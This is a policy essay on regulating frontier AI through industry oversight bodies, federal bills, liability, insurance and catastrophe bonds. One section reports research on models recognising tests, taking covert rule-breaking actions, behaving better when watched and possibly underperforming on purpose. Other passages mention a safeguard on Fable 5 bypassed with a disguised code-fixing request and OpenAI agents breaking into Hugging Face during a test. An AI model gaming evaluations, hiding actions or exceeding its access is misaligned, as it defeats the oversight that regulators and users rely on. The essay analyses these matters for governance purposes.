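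In one of his examples, a new model scores above a set level on a test for biological risk. Its developer must then run more tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the developer has to reduce the risk or withhold the model. A developer that released it anyway would face a fine and the suspension of the model, and in extreme cases the body could bar a company from operating. If the Forum failed to act, the agency could sue.

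Three months later, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) filled in the details and changed several. Membership would begin at 10²⁶ training operations, and only the supervising agency could change that threshold, since existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves. Developers would elect the industry directors instead of each having a seat. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, and a new independent director would need majority support from each group.

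The July design also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Examiners would look at test results and at how the developer selected its data, trained the model and monitored it after release. A developer that disputed a finding would first enter a settlement process meant to fix the problem. Few cases would reach a formal ruling, which the developer could appeal to the board, then the agency, then the courts. The industry body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would keep the power to suspend a model or impose a large fine.

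Thomas would build the agency from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. He would fund the industry body with a charge on compute providers, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The charge would make the body less dependent on any one developer and require foreign companies to contribute when they use American servers. The design does not make access to compute depend on passing the tests.

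It does give cloud companies a limited gatekeeping role. They could offer a foreign model with unpublished weights only after the industry body had certified that version for American customers. The agency would keep a register of published-weight models that had passed, and anyone deploying one would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Foreign developers would have no vote on these rules, partly because their staff could not get clearance for secret tests of cyber and biological capabilities.

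### From a federal plan to a voluntary one

Under Hassabis's plan, published two weeks before Thomas's July design, a new body would test models for cyber and biological capabilities and for deception up to 30 days before release. The laboratories would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. During the voluntary first phase, a developer could ignore a bad result. Hassabis hopes the prestige of being tested will attract companies.

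Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the first phase would achieve much. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said, according to TechCentral. He pointed out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. Hassabis also wants the test to apply to Chinese models, but has not explained how an American body would get hold of them.

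The developers had a recent reason to want a more predictable system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they did so by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic cut off access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Also in June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

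The government at first seemed likely to create the new body itself. Thomas's July article cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a Finra-style regulator under the SEC. The White House reportedly drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected in public. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

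OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, the planned body was named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on Finra. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would have no government oversight and that its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

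SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also define what the laboratories' existing voluntary promises require in practice. 李 reports that SAFA's planners had not settled who could join or whether it would run tests itself. They did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to take part in the first round of evaluations.

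Unlike Finra, SAFA would have no statute behind it, so a developer that failed its tests could leave and go on selling its models. Members that agreed to hold back a product could also break antitrust law, because they are competitors, so Thomas wants Congress to grant an exemption. SAFA could still produce useful standards, which a later law could make binding.

The White House also took a voluntary approach, signing an accord on frontier AI with six companies on 29 September. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines agreed at a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how it will stop its models getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal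 standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

None of these milestones requires a model to pass a test before release. The companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement Weil objects to, and face no legal penalty for missing a date. But the accord covers Meta, which SAFA's first round probably would not. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the voluntary commitment published by the White House and leading developers as a welcome step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

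### Agencies, judges and private assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans for federal law in June 2026, before they began work on SAFA. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published its own in August. These plans differ most over who could stop a release.

| Plan | Developers or models covered | Who examines the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models, with no figure given | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | Only the developer |
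| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | An agency, or a court at its request |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus $100 million a year spent on training | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |

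OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compulsory test that models would not have to pass before release. CAISI would assess the model and its safeguards, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings with its response and decide for itself whether to release the model, so the main consequence of a bad result would be publicity. Companies could face penalties for breaking transparency, reporting and safety rules, and federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had skipped evaluation.

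OpenAI's plan would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff or computers. That protects companies from an agency that delays everything, but an underfunded agency would let models through untested. The compulsory tests would start only once CAISI had enough expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

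Anthropic (2026) proposes a law requiring developers to test their own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to bring in an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, and question its staff. It would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk.

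A developer might look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

The framework offers several ways to block a dangerous model and leaves the choice to lawmakers. In one version, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, had used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could also include a rule that prevents the agency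 from acting solely on its own view of the risk.

The bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October sets a higher bar for stopping a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

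"Imminent" may be the harder condition to meet. Before release, the government would have to show that harm was close even though nobody outside the company had used the model. Imminence is much easier to show once an attack is under way, so the power might work better for recalling a model than for blocking its release.

Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. Developers could pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule would keep developers from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would deal with this better.

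The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in its June framework that federal law should do this only if it matched or exceeded the strongest measures the company had proposed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have written their own draft.

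ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that public examiners assess developers from the beginning. They would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself.

The verifiers' role would grow in stages. At first, only the government would examine developers. Once the regulator certified that enough qualified verifiers existed for a given risk, the government and a verifier of the developer's choice would each examine the developer. In the last stage, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while continuing to do some examinations itself. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could take more than a set share of its income from one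 developer.

ARI's plan depends heavily on whether the government can hire skilled AI engineers. Thomas estimates that they earn about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. If that didn't attract enough people, the examiners might have less expertise than the companies they examined. This risk is the main argument for an industry body.

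In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would also end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

None of these federal plans was law when Tam surveyed them in late November. By 1 December, Dario Amodei had called in a new essay for further state and federal measures that would work as speed limits on frontier development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026).

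### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Developers might also accept a test voluntarily if they got something in return. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed such an exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

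Thomas's April article examines a "private governance" model of this kind. If one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the body's licence, every member would lose its protection. Developers would thus have reason to join a strict body and to watch one another, much as clearing members do. But Thomas notes that the plan also allows small, specialised bodies. Their members would face little peer pressure, so he would require a minimum number of members.

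California's Senate Bill 813 applies a similar idea. A state commission would license "independent verification organisations", which could give the companies they verified some protection from liability. Thomas objects that participation is voluntary, so a developer could still gain an advantage by skipping the checks. The bill was pending when he wrote in April 2026, and it is not among the state laws Tam described in November.

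Protecting certified developers from liability could undermine the other parts of an entry scheme. Suppose a customer uses a certified model to attack a hospital and causes $30 million of damage. If the developer's protection were complete, the hospital could sue only the attacker, who might have no money. The developer's insurer would owe nothing, nor would a fund that covered only developers' legal liability. Anthropic and ARI reject any immunity for developers that comply with the rules they propose, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection. Their plans would leave victims with a claim but no assurance that anyone could pay it.

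### Expulsion and due process

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that an AI version of Finra could shut a company out of its market, a power that normally belongs to government. Expelling a laboratory or blocking its model could waste billions of dollars and years of research. Courts also require public officials to keep the final say when Congress gives a private group such coercive power.

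In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a brokerage firm challenged Finra's attempt to expel it through a fast-track process. Early in the case, a federal appeals court found that Finra probably could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Finra could still discipline its members, but it could no longer impose expulsion, its most serious penalty, as quickly.

According to Cato, the legal remedy weakens the case for an industry body. Every extra review or appeal slows the body down, and speed was a main reason for not using a government agency. Government review of the securities exchanges grew over several decades. In the 1930s the SEC expected to use its powers over the exchanges only as a last resort, but in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC review. An AI body might likewise come to function as a government agency.

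Cato proposes instead that several private bodies develop tests, each in its own field and under an agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biological risk body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common minimum standards. The private bodies could test models and recommend fixes, but an agency would either make any decision to suspend a model or exclude a company, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

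This works well for risks that an existing agency understands, but no agency is the obvious choice to supervise tests for loss of control. Cato acknowledges that developers might also try to choose the most lenient body to test their models.

Thomas's July design already meets part of the objection. The agency must approve every rule, only it can impose the heaviest penalties, and a developer can take its case to court. He also wants limits on the agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The industry body's directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The controls on Fable 5 suggest that companies need protection from sudden government decisions as well as private ones. An industry body alone would not provide that protection. Anthropic's draft bill is meant to provide it by barring every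 other federal agency from halting a model.

A remaining difficulty is that a developer could publish its model's weights during an appeal, and a later ruling could not bring them back. By contrast, a broker that keeps trading for another month may lose more of its customers' money, but a court can still close it afterwards. Cato would have Congress decide in advance whether a developer could deploy under temporary safeguards. For a model whose weights would be published, ARI's approach is safer because the order takes effect first and the government must justify it to a court within days. A wrongly blocked developer would lose some time but could still release its model later.

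### What a passed test proves

Entry tests assume that a model will behave after release as it did in the test, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

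There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so their exact figures are a poor guide to the models an entry body would test today.

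A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Let p be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and r the share of test cases it recognises. Assume that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and that the cases are independent. The chance that it passes n cases without a single failure is

P = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

If the model misbehaves 1% of the time and never recognises a test, it has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 test cases without misbehaving. If it recognises 90% of the cases and always behaves well in those, the chance rises to 61%. If it recognises every case, it will pass regardless of how many are run.

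Some tests are easier for a model to game than others. When examiners test a model's ability, such as whether it can help design a weapon, they can prompt or train it to do its best. The model might still deliberately underperform, but it would have to keep doing so despite the prompting and training. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are easier to game, and they matter most for deception and loss of control.

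Tests could use cases drawn from real work, which are harder to recognise as tests. Examiners can also check what happens outside the test. Thomas and ARI would have them inspect a company's practices throughout a model's life. Anthropic would require developers to report within 15 days if a model seriously deceived them outside a test designed to provoke deception. These measures make a false pass less harmful because someone might notice the problem later, but that could be too late for a model with published weights.

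Tests can also miss faults unrelated to recognition. Within days of Fable 5's launch, outside researchers got round its safeguard with a request that looked like ordinary programming work. Hassabis's proposed body would handle such a flaw through a planned repair process after release. A certificate is therefore better evidence that a developer has looked for known dangers than that no dangers remain.

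Some harm also happens before a model reaches the gate. In July 2026, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Thomas's July design and ARI's blueprint both apply to models in internal use, so they could at least set rules for how a developer runs such tests.

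## Capital, insurance and bonds as a condition of entry

No entry test catches every danger, so several proposals would also require a developer to show that it could pay for the harm it caused. That would protect victims and could make a developer more careful if it would otherwise be judgment-proof, meaning it had too few assets to pay damages.

### How much a developer will spend on safety

Suppose a developer has assets A and could cause harm H. It can't lose more than A in court, so it weighs a precaution against the smaller of the two. If the precaution costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of the harm from p to q, society benefits when c is less than (p − q) × H. The developer will take the precaution only when

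c ≤ (p − q) × min(A, H).

For example, a precaution might cost $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Society would avoid $500 million a year in expected harm. A developer with $10 billion at stake would save only 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so it would decline. It would take the precaution only if it had at least $40 billion at stake, because 0.5% of $40 billion is $200 million.

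This assumes that victims always win in court and that the developer cares only about damages. Concern for its reputation would make the developer more careful, and the difficulty of proving what caused an accident would make it less careful.

The largest developers now have more than $40 billion at stake. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1 trillion. Shareholders could lose all of that, so they should want the precaution in the example. But victims could not collect $1 trillion, because the shares would fall sharply after a disaster.

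The gap between a company's incentive to prevent harm and society's also reopens when the harm exceeds what the company has at stake. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a loss that size from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $80 billion a year to society, but only $5 billion to a company with $1 trillion at stake.

Developers may also misjudge the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls this a form of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. Similarly, the most successful AI developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. In the example, if a developer with $100 billion at stake thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would value the precaution at $50 million and decline it. Requiring the developer to hold more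 capital would not help much, because it would still rely on its own estimate.

### Holding capital

Under a capital requirement, a developer would have to hold, say, $40 billion of its own money before it received a licence. To make sure the money was still there after an accident, the regulator would need to require the developer to keep it in safe assets, rather than shares of other AI companies, and out of reach of lenders and suppliers.

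This could be expensive. If investors expect to earn six percentage points more than safe assets pay, setting aside $40 billion costs $2.4 billion a year, twelve times the cost of the precaution. The cost may be lower, since a company that holds so much in safe assets is a less risky investment. The same capital would also encourage other precautions and pay victims. But a smaller developer might be unable to raise it.

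A developer could try to avoid the requirement by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, deals with a similar problem in liability law. It would treat a parent company as a developer if it had day-to-day managerial control over how the subsidiary built, tested or released models. Passive investors would not be liable.

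### Insurance for critical AI occurrences

With insurance, a developer pays a yearly premium instead of setting aside the whole sum. Trout would require frontier developers to insure against "critical AI occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A law might define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the use of a biological or similar weapon, or damage to critical infrastructure.

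The developer would be strictly liable for these events, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Its liability would also be exclusive, so nobody else would owe damages, even if a customer or cloud provider had contributed to the harm.

Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to supply. Suppose a developer, a cloud provider and a hospital could each be held liable for the same $1 billion of damage, and each insures against the full amount. Their insurers may have to commit $3 billion in total. If only the developer can be held liable, $1 billion of cover is enough, and insurers spend less on lawsuits over who was to blame.

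Trout would cap the developer's liability, because premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitive. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap well above the company's likely assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore still increase the money available for compensation. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers take more care, and expects they would scale back their work instead.

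The Future of Life Institute's bill would do the opposite of exclusive liability by extending joint and several liability for a defective model to any distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. A hospital that used a model carelessly could therefore have to pay for the harm, whereas under exclusive liability it would have little financial reason to prevent a critical occurrence.

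Both proposals treat developers as best placed to prevent harm. Trout cites research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, and that developers know more about the models than users do. If that is right, holding developers exclusively liable makes insurance cheaper and reduces precautions only slightly. It would be a poor choice for accidents that depend mainly on how a customer sets up the model.

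### When insurance makes developers more careful

Suppose the developer with $10 billion must insure the remaining $90 billion of possible harm. If the premium equaled the expected loss, it would be 1% of $90 billion, or $900 million a year. The precaution would reduce the premium to $450 million. The developer would then take the precaution, because it would save $450 million on insurance and $50 million on its own expected losses, which together equal the full benefit to society.

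If the premium stayed at $900 million whatever the developer did, the precaution would still save the developer only $50 million. If the policy also covered the first $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer nothing, leaving it with even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. In this example, the precaution would have to lower the premium by at least $150 million, on top of the $50 million saving, to change the developer's decision.

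The American government once based each nuclear plant's fee for cover on the plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*). This did little to encourage care. A premium based only on training compute would have the same weakness, since it would reward smaller training runs but no other precaution.

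Weil would have insurers also consider safety tests and how widely a developer deploys its models. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish weights or an unexpected capability would trigger a reassessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't judge the risk, so a developer could save money by giving them better information.

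Requiring insurance could also reduce the winner's curse, because the price would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's. But insurers face a winner's curse too, since the cheapest policy may come from the insurer that most underestimates the danger. Trout notes that insurers tend to charge extra for uncertain risks, probably to avoid this mistake.

Weil and Trout disagree about competition. Weil expects it to keep prices accurate, since insurers lose customers if they charge too much and pay more in claims if they charge too little. Trout expects insurers to pool their money and stop competing. He thinks they could then pay for safety research and insist on precautions without worrying that a rival would copy their work or take their customers.

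Both may be right, but for losses of different sizes. Several insurers could compete to sell a $50 million policy, but a policy covering tens of billions would probably require most of the industry to pool its capacity. A pool that large could overcharge, so Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to form their own insurer.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is more sceptical. It argues that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall exposure to attacks, and that the largest AI risks may be even harder to price and reduce.

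Weil acknowledges that insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer that would be bankrupted by a disaster has little reason to charge for the part of the loss it could never pay. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the disaster that nearly happened. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe. Companies might respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety.

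### How a catastrophe bond would work

A developer could instead raise money from investors before any incident by setting up a separate company to sell them a catastrophe bond. That company would hold their money in safe assets as collateral, and the developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If an event specified in the contract (the trigger) happened, some or all of the collateral would go towards paying for the harm, and investors would lose that amount. Because the money is already set aside, the bond avoids the risk that an insurer will be unable to pay.

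AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make a minimum level of this cover a condition of a licence. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top to compensate for the uncertainty, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. A 12% coupon on a $400 million bond would cost the developer $48 million a year.

It is hard to choose what should trigger a payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would be fairly accurate, but could delay payment to victims for years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not correspond to real harm. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a certain level would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but a careful developer might pay for a careless one.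 AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two methods, so that a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court later releases it.

The coupon would have to change with the developer's safety record to encourage care. AI Frontiers proposes an independent index of safety practices, with a surcharge for developers that score badly. If investors kept the same pricing formula and the index recognised the precaution in the earlier example, the coupon would fall by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. A bond of $4.3 billion to $6 billion would then save the developer the extra $150 million it needed. Insurance priced at the expected loss would have to cover $30 billion to have the same effect.

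The smaller bond would not be much cheaper, though. Without the precaution, a $5 billion bond would cost $250 million to $350 million a year, compared with $300 million for the $30 billion of insurance. The developer would be equally careful with either, but the bond would give victims only a sixth as much cover. Real insurers would charge for uncertainty, which would reduce insurance's advantage.

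Investors may not want AI catastrophe bonds in large amounts. Ordinary catastrophe bonds are attractive because hurricanes have little connection with the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably hit technology shares at the same time as the bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that weak demand would be a useful warning that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors did not understand the bonds.

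### What insurers offer in late 2026

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, sells a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. If that policy covered the harm in the example and its premium equaled the expected payout, a developer that spent $200 million on the precaution would save $250,000 on its premium.

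OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. The company was considering using investors' money for lawsuits that could cost billions.

| Condition | Extra amount needed if the developer has $10 billion at stake | Amount reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
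| Capital | $30 billion | $131 billion on hand at Anthropic |
| Insurance, priced at the expected loss | $30 billion | $50 million limit at Munich Re; about $300 million in total for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Catastrophe bond, with a coupon of five to seven times the expected loss | $4.3 billion to $6 billion | $350 million to $500 million for a first industry-wide market, as estimated by AI Frontiers |

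Nick Studer, who runs the insurance broker Marsh Risk, told The Wall Street Journal that there was too little capacity (the money insurers are willing to put at risk) to cover every risk the AI boom was creating, though he said this was changing. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sold that much. Both men have a commercial interest in describing a large unmet need.

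Anthropic similarly warned prospective shareholders in its October prospectus that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review reports. Companies usually list every plausible risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone doesn't prove that cover is unavailable. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

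Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that draws on an article in The Information.

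These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared so far. AIG, for example, obtained the right to use an exclusion but had no plans to do so. The exclusions also mostly apply to companies that use AI, while developers have their own policies. They could still affect developers indirectly. If a hospital were uninsured for a claim, for example, the victim would have more reason to pursue the company that made the model.

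CSIS attributes the shortage partly to the risk that a fault in one model could harm thousands of customers at once. Insurers can usually count on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but here they might have to pay all of them together. They also struggle to see how a customer uses AI, and past claims offer little guidance on cost. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost more than a billion.

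### If a developer cannot buy the required cover

A law requiring $30 billion of insurance would currently stop frontier development, unless the regulator granted exemptions. Insurance requirements can block an activity even when nobody intends them as a ban. According to CSIS, American and European sanctions cut Iranian oil shipments off from liability insurance in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports required this insurance, so tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

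Weil argues that a developer that can't afford its premium should slow down or change direction. This makes sense when insurers charge careless developers more than careful ones. If insurers won't cover either kind, the requirement doesn't help the regulator tell which developers are safer.

It is unclear how much new insurance a mandate would attract. Weil expects developers to buy too little voluntarily, because they have no reason to insure against damages they could never be made to pay. Trout adds that a mandate would make safer companies buy insurance as well as riskier ones, which should lower premiums. But Lewin-Smith's account suggests that the largest developers already want more cover than insurers will sell. Forcing them to buy it could raise the price without getting insurers to offer much more.

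A workable law could start by requiring an amount of coverage the market can supply and increase it over time. It could also let developers combine insurance with bonds and their own capital. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. CSIS points out that a captive mostly moves money within the same company. A regulator should therefore count a captive as the developer's own capital, and count as insurance only the risk it passes to outside insurers.

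Money for larger losses would have to come from elsewhere, such as other developers or the government. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop. Trout goes further and proposes that the government insure developers directly against risks that no private insurer could cover. Any developer above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated danger. Paying the fee would be a condition of using that much compute, but passing a safety test would not.

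Because the fee is due before training, it could discourage a reckless run even if the resulting disaster left nobody able to pay or collect damages. Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, giving more public funding to projects that several developers had contributed to.

### Minimum amounts in current bills

No bill setting a minimum amount of capital or insurance for frontier developers appears to have reached Congress or a state legislature. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists the main parts of the FRONTIER Act as transparency, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power and limits on state law. Weil says the Act would have to be amended to link its audits to insurance. Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft bill lists no duty to prove ability to pay. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers liable without requiring them to hold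 capital or buy insurance.

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Liability insurers would then have little to pay out, however high the minimum coverage.

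The White House's voluntary accord might lead insurers to put some pressure on AI companies, even without a mandate. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives because of a safety problem reported internally under the accord. That would put the executives' own money at risk, but it would not create a fund for victims.

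### Estimating losses without past claims

A legislature that wanted to set a minimum would need some idea of how large the losses could be. Weil points out that insurers priced cover for satellites, cyberattacks and the first nuclear reactors before they had much experience of losses. Insurers can set a cautious price when the evidence is poor, but that price depends heavily on judgment.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, though those earning less than $10 million from the relevant policies are exempt. The Treasury receives combined, anonymous results.

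In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers are given the exact location of the crash and assumptions about how long the cloud service will be down. They estimate their losses, including property damage and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. Losses in one earlier model of an attack on nuclear plants exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

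An AI version could help a legislature choose a minimum amount of cover. But it would estimate only the damage from an assumed disaster, and a premium also depends on how likely that disaster is. In the earlier example, the exercise might produce the $100 billion damage estimate, but it would not show whether the yearly chance was 1% or 0.01%.

Trout's government insurance plan uses a survey to estimate the probability. Independent experts and developers would answer questions such as how likely a particular disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of compute. They would also predict how other people would answer. The method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, pays more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Its information score is

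log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share).

If people predict that 20% of the group will answer "1% a year", that answer scores about 0.56 when 35% give it and about −0.69 when only 10% do. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so answering honestly should give them the best chance of a high score, as long as most others do too.

Developers would still have a reason to report low risks, because the survey results would determine their fees. Trout would leave out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, make sure most respondents were independent, and fine anyone who colluded. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey could only collect what experts already believed, and they might all be wrong about a kind of accident that had never happened.

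Bond prices would offer another estimate, but they are hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could mean that investors expected to lose 2% a year and wanted five times that amount on top, or that they expected to lose 4% and wanted twice that amount on top. The first bonds would therefore show what investors charged to take the risk, but not how likely they thought a disaster was.

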